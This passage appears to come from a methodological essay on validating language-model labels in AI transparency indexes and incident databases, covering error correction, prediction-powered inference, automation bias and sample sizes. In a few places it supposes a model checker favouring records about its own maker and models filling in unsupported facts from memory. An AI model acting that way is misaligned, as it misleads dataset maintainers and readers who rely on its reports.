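Suppose that a model errs on 5% of records. If a second model has the same error rate and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, both will be wrong on 2.6% of records. If a person errs on 15% of records but the correlation is only 0.1, the person and the first model will both be wrong on 1.5%. The person is then the better second checker despite making three times as many errors, although there would be more disagreements to resolve. If the person's correlation were 0.3, the shared errors would rise to 3.1% and the second model would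 be the better checker. So the argument for a human check rests partly on a correlation that these studies mostly don't report. Kohli does estimate that ten people's votes on the same items are equivalent to about four to six independent votes, roughly twice the number for the nine models.

Human assessors have conflicts of interest too. In October 2025, Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google, which the index scores. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that the scores were final by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that another author independently reviewed his contributions. A maintainer can handle a model's conflict of interest similarly, by disclosing which model was used and having someone else check the records about its maker. However, a popular model can bring the same bias to many datasets at once, while a biased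 person affects only the few they work on.

The thermometer reply works well against favouritism and correlated errors, as long as the sample includes enough of the records where those problems would appear. An average error rate can hide a problem with one company. A random sample of 130 from the index's 1,300 scores would contain about 10 for Anthropic. If the model's error rate were 5% in general and 20% for Anthropic, those 10 scores would contain about two errors, compared with half an error at the general rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing whether a model treats its maker differently therefore requires checking many more of the maker's records than a simple random sample would include.

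A human check answers the circularity objection only if it is independent. People who see the model's answer first may go along with it, and if they ask a chatbot for help, the check again compares one model with another. The superconductor audit had a similar weakness, since a person mainly reviewed what the two models had rejected.

Calibration also goes out of date. A company can replace a model without changing its name, and the companies under review can change how they write once they know what the checker scores highly. An error rate measured in January may not hold in December, so the human sample has to be repeated whenever the model, the prompt or the style of the documents changes.

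The reply also doesn't help when the people and the model rely on the same faulty source. Finding the error then takes a court filing, a company record or a call to someone who was there.

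## What do checking errors do to scores, counts and trends?

Readers of an index or incident database mostly see totals, such as a company's score or the number of severe incidents in a year. Errors in individual records partly cancel out in a total, because a missed disclosure and a falsely credited one together leave a company's score unchanged. The errors that don't cancel can look like a real difference between companies or a real change over time.

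### Scores

Suppose two companies have each disclosed 60 of an index's 100 indicators. One publishes everything in English on its own website, and the model finds 95% of it. The other spreads its disclosures over Chinese-language pages and PDFs, and the model finds 75%. The model also wrongly gives each company a point for 5% of the indicators it hasn't disclosed:

- first company: 60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.05 = 59
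- second company: 60 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.05 = 47

The 12-point gap comes entirely from the search.

If the model had the same error rates for every company, the ranking would stay the same, but the gaps between scores would shrink. At 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a company that deserves 80 points gets 61 and one that deserves 20 gets 19, so a real gap of 60 points becomes 42.

Omissions can also distort comparisons between years. The Foundation Model Transparency Index averaged 58 in 2024, according to the security firm RockCyber, and 40.69 in 2025, a fall of about 17 points. The fall would have looked like 27 points if the 2025 average had used the scores from before the companies replied. Missed disclosures explain only part of the difference between those two estimates.

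### A count that falls when nothing has changed

Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are actually severe. The model that labels them has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The maintainers then replace it with a better model, which has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Severe incidents flagged | Other incidents flagged | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 160 | 80 | 240 |
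| New model | 180 | 16 | 196 |

The count falls by 44, or 18%, even though nothing in the world has changed. A reader who compares the two figures could wrongly conclude that AI has become safer.

A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, where it turns the share of people who test positive for a disease into an estimate of the share who have it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an item can be flagged:

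flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old model, this is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 0.20, or 200 incidents. For the new one, it is 0.176 ÷ 0.88, which is also 0.20. The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which incidents are severe.

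The ratio between the two models' counts depends on how common severe incidents are, so a ratio measured on one year's data can't be relied on to rescale the old model's counts for other years. Here the ratio is 196 ÷ 240, or 0.82. In a year with 400 severe incidents, the old model would flag 380 and the new one 372, but scaling the old count by this ratio would give 310. It is safer to relabel the whole series with the new model, or to correct each model's counts with its own error rates.

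The correction is of little use for rare categories. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so it would flag 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar. When it flagged fewer than that, the formula gave a negative share of similar pairs, which the researchers replaced with zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents' work flagged nothing in one batch. Because the judge is known to miss most failures, no formula can recover the true number of failures in that batch from the count of zero.

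### When the error rates change

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works if severe incidents become more or less common. But it works only if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Suppose that the next year again brings 1,000 incidents, 200 of them severe, but many are of a new kind that the old model often misses. Its sensitivity drops to 60%, and it flags 120 + 80 = 200 incidents. The maintainers, who don't know about the drop, correct the count with last year's error rates:

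(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.143

They publish a corrected count of 143 severe incidents, down from 200. That is a fall of 29%, while the raw count fell by 17%, so in this case the correction exaggerates a false trend. Dividing by 0.70 magnifies the mistake, and a smaller divisor would magnify it more.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, assessed Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval, from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points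 ahead, was too wide to show which model was better.

Error rates could easily differ between AI companies too, for reasons beyond language. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found that models labelling texts sometimes filled in missing facts from memory, but only when a name matched a well-known figure. Of the labels the models added this way, 98.6% were true of the famous namesake, but the text supported none of them. A model might similarly fill in a fact missing from OpenAI's documents, but not one missing from the documents of a small developer absent from its training data.

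Memory could also distort a relabelled series, because a model that remembers only the older incidents may have different error rates for different years.

### Combining model labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, and the maintainers measure how far the model's labels are off on average:

estimated share = model's share in all records + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

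In the example, the old model flags 24% of the 1,000 incidents. Suppose people label 200 more, drawn at random from the same source. The model flags 48 of these and people judge 40 to be severe, so the average difference between the human and model labels is (40 − 48) ÷ 200 = −0.04. The corrected estimate of the share of severe incidents is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that its method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model. A bad model makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. The guarantee does require correct human labels on a random sample of the records in question. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the model. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

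Here are the approximate 95% margins of error for the example, in percentage points either side of 20%, with 200 human labels in every case:

| Method | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The maintainers would get a better estimate by ignoring the old model's labels than by applying the standard correction to them. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they tested seven models as judges of chatbot answers. No model's corrected estimate was more precise than one from human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier set of answers, even the small GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise corrected estimate than human labels alone.

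The standard correction's one advantage is that it may still work with last year's human sample. Suppose the true share of severe incidents doubles to 40%. The old model now flags 38%, and the correction gives the right answer, 0.28 ÷ 0.70 = 40%. Prediction-powered inference with last year's difference gives 38 − 4 = 34%. Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels every year, but those labels also protect it against changes in the model's error rates.

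Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, applies the same idea to individual records. Researchers can then use the records in a regression, for example to test whether severity has risen more for chatbots than for robotaxis. In its simplest form, each record that people have checked gets a new value:

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) ÷ chance of being checked

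Unchecked records keep the model's label, which is 1 for severe and 0 for not severe. Suppose people check one record in five and find one that the model wrongly flagged as severe. Its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2 = −4. A label of −4 is meaningless for a single incident, but in a total it cancels the four similar mistakes that, on average, went unchecked. The maintainers must know each record's chance of being checked, and that chance can't be zero for any record.

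On 18 labelling tasks, the method had little bias and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But neither method can make a comparison between two companies reliable if people have checked only a few records from each. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 5.

### Choosing a model can mean choosing a result

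A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its labels will support the right conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects than an old one, with a true effect of 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made its mistakes at random gave an estimate of 0.62. One that was 93.6% accurate but missed side effects mostly among patients on the new drug gave 0.37, and one that was 93.8% accurate but missed them mostly among patients on the old drug gave 1.43.

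Yang and Wang had eight models relabel the texts from two published studies. In a trial of a literacy programme, human scores of pupils' essays had given an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The second study had found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more than it blamed them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that finding. The original labels came from crowd workers and may also contain errors, but the models contradict each other, so they can't all be right.

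The largest test is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, their term for wrong conclusions, deliberate or accidental, that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. With GPT-4o's labels, tests found a difference in 26% of cases where human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed.

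These models are now old, and better ones should make fewer errors. Baumann and colleagues also counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so some of the "errors" are small changes in borderline results. But they had removed texts on which people disagreed, which makes the task easier than real work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' labels generally vary more between prompts on such texts.

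Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses, without changing its meaning, shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. A company that wanted to show its incidents were becoming less severe could try several reasonable prompts and publish the most flattering result. Choosing the model and prompt in advance, and reporting every combination tried, would make this harder.

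Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections like those above. Replacing some model labels with human ones left false findings at 30–38%. One correction cut them to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections could add up to 60 percentage points to the share of real differences missed. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. If a corrected trend in an incident database shows no change, the reason may therefore be that people checked too few records.

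### Reading the OECD's trends

The OECD's February 2026 paper on trends in AI incidents tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which can fall while the number of cases rises. If reports on child safety go from 100 to 120 while all reports go from 1,000 to 1,500, the theme's share drops from 10% to 8%.

Without published error rates, readers can't correct the monitor's figures themselves. Take again the invented classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and 10 real cases among 1,000 events a day. Three very different changes would all raise its daily count by about half:

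| | Real cases | Events flagged | Share of AI events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 19.4 | 1.9% |
| Real cases double | 20 | 28.8 | 2.9% |
| AI news doubles, real cases don't | 10 | 29.4 | 1.5% |
| Specificity falls to 98% | 10 | 29.3 | 2.9% |

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news, as the OECD does, helps separate growth in coverage from growth in harm. In a January talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI-related events was stable. By December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* stated that the share had fallen. But the share can fall just because newspapers print more about AI products, and it can rise because of either a real increase in harm or a less accurate classifier.

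The OECD has changed its classifier at least once. Until November 2024, it used older machine-learning techniques, and it is now relabelling the earlier records with its language models. Until it finishes, a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the change of classifier, and someone who downloads the 2023 figures twice may get different numbers. The OECD may have changed the classifier again since then. The models' explanations for recent entries mention categories such as "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which the published method doesn't list.

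Some entries from 4 and 5 December 2026 show what the total of about 19,660 includes. Two of them appear to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. A romance scam in Taiwan counts as an incident, although the OECD's definition requires actual harm and bank staff and police stopped the scam before the victim lost any money. Warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn each count as a hazard, so public warnings also raise the total.

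The OECD could use a human-labelled sample from each year to find duplicates and wrong labels and correct its counts for them. The sample wouldn't show whether harm had increased or journalists had become more interested in it. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) likewise acknowledge that deepfake scams are prominent among their additions because they are prominent in the news. Separating harm from coverage requires records that don't depend on the press. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that anyone can submit to its monitor. Those sources also have gaps, but if court cases and news reports about the same kind of harm rose together, media attention would be a less likely explanation for the rise.

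## How should people and models divide the checking?

Maintainers can use a human-labelled sample to correct a total, but a wrong company name in an incident entry stays wrong until someone checks that entry. Few maintainers have time to check everything by hand. A model can take on part of the work in four main ways, and each lets different errors through.

| Arrangement | What it catches best | What gets through |
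|---|---|---|
| A model extracts, a person verifies | Wrong values that the source plainly contradicts | Facts the model left out, and plausible wrong answers |
| A person extracts, a model verifies | Some slips and omissions | Errors the model accepts because they are already in the table |
| Both work separately, a third party settles differences | Anything they disagree on | Mistakes they share |
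| A model works alone, people check a sample | Errors in the sample, which show how common errors are | Nearly all the errors outside the sample |

### A model extracts and a person verifies

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted data extraction with extraction by people working without AI, in six medical reviews that were still under way. The study used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet. Blinded adjudicators judged 9,341 data points from 63 studies.

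| | Claude plus a human verifier | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Time per study | 41 minutes less (median) | – |

The AI-assisted arm was faster and slightly more accurate, although the team found it hard to track time consistently. The 95% intervals for accuracy don't overlap (90.4% to 91.6% for the AI-assisted arm, and 88.3% to 89.6% for the other). But they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 answers were independent, and one misunderstood paper can cause several errors, so the real uncertainty is larger.

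The two arms had about the same rate of major errors, meaning errors that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects them. Each arm still made roughly four major errors per study, out of about 148 data points. Missing data was the most common error in both arms, which makes sense for the verifiers because omissions tend to be missed during verification.

A much smaller pilot in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* supports the same conclusion. Two researchers were 85% accurate and took 83 seconds per task when they could refer to AI extractions, compared with 80% and 114 seconds without them. They said the AI's answers needed checking but helped them find the right part of the paper.

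### A person extracts and a model verifies

The reverse arrangement did badly in a test by Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents on health and urban planning and a finished table of data from them, and asked it to review the table. Claude caught two of the 39 errors they had planted, which included wrong dates and text swapped between columns or sources.

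That model is now old, and it had to review five documents at once. A current model would probably catch many more. Still, it seems safer to have the model answer the question before it sees the finished table. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes a pipeline in which GPT-4 finds the relevant tables and passages in each paper, extracts the evidence, and only then compares the result with the human record, with a person settling any disagreement.

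Published savings from this kind of verification can be misleading. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) had a model verify about 7,000 fields in 200 applications, and reports that 76% of the model's verdicts needed no human intervention. These verdicts were either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a false alarm over a capital letter. But someone had to look at the verdicts to learn which ones were correct, and a maintainer who doesn't know in advance which 76% to trust has to look at them too.

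### Both work separately

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled what short texts revealed about the speaker, and saw the model's labels only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. In a batch of more than 10,000 examples, the model had caught some that people overlooked. One was an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests the speaker is vegetarian.

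A model can also be a cheap second screener. A person screening abstracts alone has about a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). If a model missed 10% of relevant studies and the team kept every record that either screener selected, only 1.3% of relevant studies would be lost (0.13 × 0.10), assuming the misses were independent. The loss would be higher if the person and the model tended to miss the same studies.

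Settling disagreements takes the most work. The two arms of the Gartlehner study gave different answers for 22.8% of data points, or about 2,130. Someone also has to reject the model's errors. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 5.2% of the model's answers were completely false, and false answers were more common when the article didn't report the item.

### Do people notice the model's mistakes?

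People who review a model's output tend to go along with it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination and tagged it with any of 20 themes. Some annotators saw GPT-4's suggested tags and others didn't.

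A majority of the five annotators chose about 40% of GPT-4's tags when they weren't shown them as suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they were. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, so a researcher counting themes would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster.

GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look much better than it was. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A maintainer who has people approve the model's labels for the validation sample will therefore overestimate the model's accuracy.

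These were crowd workers doing a subjective task, and specialists might resist bad suggestions better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that suggests they do, but not by enough. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

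Showing reviewers the model's reasoning doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations gave no significant protection. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made the output easy to verify. People also relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. These findings favour showing dataset reviewers a quotation and its place in the document instead of a fluent argument for the model's answer.

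The Gartlehner result shows that verification can still work when the answer is a fact someone can find on a page. It is riskier for judgements, such as the severity of an incident. A maintainer can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the review queue and removing them before publication. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 80%, a rough estimate but far better than assuming 100%.

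### Matching the effort to the field

Li and colleagues propose three tiers of automation, based on how difficult a field is and how much harm an error would do. The table shows their targets and the results with the highest recall in their own test, averaged over 58 medical trials.

| Tier | Type of data | Target recall / precision | Best recall, with its precision | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
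| 1 | Study information, such as location | 80% / 90% | 84% / 89% | Glance at flagged items |
| 2 | Study quality | 85% / 95% | 78% / 95% | Interpret unclear cases |
| 3 | Statistical results | 90% / 95% | 76% / 95% | Verify the main results against the source |

Li and colleagues call the first tier "achievable now", but in their averaged results no combination of model and prompt met both targets, even in that tier. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may well meet both. Until a maintainer has tested that, the tiers are better used to decide where to assign people than to justify leaving a field unchecked.

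*Who Fails Where?* (2026) sorts fields differently, based on results from ultrasound reports. The model was right on 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields. Errors in dates and numbers were mostly mechanical, so the study recommends checking those fields with software rules and having a person check the rest.

The two schemes treat numbers differently, but they also deal with different documents. An ultrasound report contains a few labelled measurements, while a trial may have a table with dozens of similar results, any of which could change a review's conclusion. A maintainer has to consider both the measured error rate and the consequences of an error. In an incident database, the publication date would probably belong in tier 1 and the risk category in tier 2. The names of the companies involved belong in tier 3.

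### What the guidance asks for

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for evidence reviews published a joint position on using AI. Flemyng and colleagues explain that reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, but they remain responsible for the result and must keep human oversight. They should also report the tool's version, when and why they used it, the evidence that it works, and any financial interest in it.

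The position builds on guidance called RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). It currently recommends "proceed with mitigations" for every tool based on a language model, according to Flemyng in *Right tool, right job*. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish two mitigations. Human verification, which means checking the outputs, is enough for jobs such as drafting text. Screening and data extraction need validation, which means testing whether the tool performs well enough on the review in question.

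Nobody has agreed on what "well enough" means. Cochrane, which is testing tools on 10 to 15 of its review updates, will drop an extraction tool if its sensitivity is below 92% or the top of its 95% interval is below 97%. (*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, by Gartlehner, gives the figures as 90% and 98%.) Both arms of the 2025 study, including the people working without AI, would have failed under either set of limits. The limits may be sensible goals, but a maintainer who applies them only to models could replace a model with something worse.

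### How many records must people check?

The range given earlier for eight right answers out of ten, 49% to 94%, comes from the Wilson interval, where p is the share correct in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this gives 0.717 ± 0.227.

Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt about a model's error rate. If the true rate were 3%, a random sample of 100 records would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding none is compatible with an error rate of about 3%. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of records gives a good approximation of the corresponding rate.

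| Records checked | True accuracy if 80% are right | Highest likely error rate if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 26% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 0.3% |

The size of the database hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. A sample of 400 records estimates the error rate about as precisely for 20,000 incidents as for 200,000. Each record should come from a different incident. To get an error rate for a single company or category, a maintainer has to apply the table to that group's records alone.

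People also have to check what the model rejected, as Zabaleta and Lin did with their discarded records. Suppose a model reads 10,000 articles and keeps 500 as incidents. People check 300 of those and find 285 correct, so about 475 of the 500 are real. They still don't know how many incidents the model missed among the other 9,500 articles.

They then check 300 rejected articles and find no incidents. The rejection error rate could still be 1%, which would mean 95 missed incidents and a sensitivity of only 83%:

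475 ÷ (475 + 95) ≈ 0.83

Checking 3,000 rejected articles without finding an incident would raise that lower limit to about 98%. To save time, people can check a larger share of the borderline rejections, as long as every rejected article has a known chance of selection and the estimate accounts for those chances. In a transparency index, the "not disclosed" scores correspond to the rejected articles.

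### A procedure for an index

Suppose that a team is scoring 20 companies on 100 indicators, or 2,000 scores in all. It could divide the work like this:

1. Before writing a prompt, the team draws 400 scores at random. Two people score them separately from the documents, without seeing any model output, and a third person settles disagreements. The team uses 100 to improve the prompt and holds back the other 300 for a final test. It also decides what error rates it will accept.
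2. Software saves a dated copy of every document and checks that it is readable. The model uses separate labels for "absent" and "unread". One unreadable document on the company's list is enough to make the label "unread", unless another document contains the answer.
3. For every "disclosed" score, the model supplies a verbatim quotation, which software looks for in the saved copy. For every "absent", it lists the documents it read and the closest passage it found.
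4. People review the high-stakes scores, such as those on safety testing and those for the company that made the model. They read the rule and the documents and give their own score before seeing the model's.
5. The team runs the final prompt on the 300 held-back scores and publishes the error rates.
6. Each company receives its scores, with the quotations and lists of documents, and has four weeks to reply. A correction needs a public document from before the cutoff date.
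7. The team records the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings and the date of each run. It repeats the test whenever any of these change.

Suppose that 120 of the 300 test scores should be "disclosed". The model finds 102 of them and wrongly labels another 6 "disclosed". It is right on 276 of the 300 scores (92%), but 18 of the 192 scores it labels "absent" (9.4%) are wrong. Across the whole index, it would produce about 1,280 "absent" labels, of which about 120 would be wrong (the sample is compatible with anything from about 80 to 180). If the team had set a 5% limit for this error rate, people would have to search again for the "absent" items, starting with the companies that disclose the most.

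The companies' replies will correct some of these mistakes, but a company has little reason to report a point it was wrongly given. Replies therefore tend to raise scores, and they help only the companies that reply. The team should check a sample of "disclosed" scores itself, and search again on behalf of companies that don't reply.

Retesting on the same 300 scores makes two models easier to compare. Suppose a new version gets 280 right instead of 276, because it fixes 12 of the old version's errors and makes 8 new ones. A split of 12 to 8 could easily be luck, so the team shouldn't yet conclude that the new version is better. If the team adjusts the prompt to get more of these 300 right, it needs a new sample for the next test.

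Models may change without notice, so regular retests are useful even when the recorded version stays the same. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a planned study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that will repeat the same extractions after a week and after a month, and will also test whether Claude can find its own errors.

An incident database could use nearly the same procedure. Its high-stakes fields are the names of the developer and deployer and whether anyone was harmed. The sample that people check has to include rejected articles. The right of reply needs more care, because a company's denial doesn't show that an incident never happened. If the documents don't settle the question, the editors can publish the reply beside the entry and mark the disputed field as unconfirmed.
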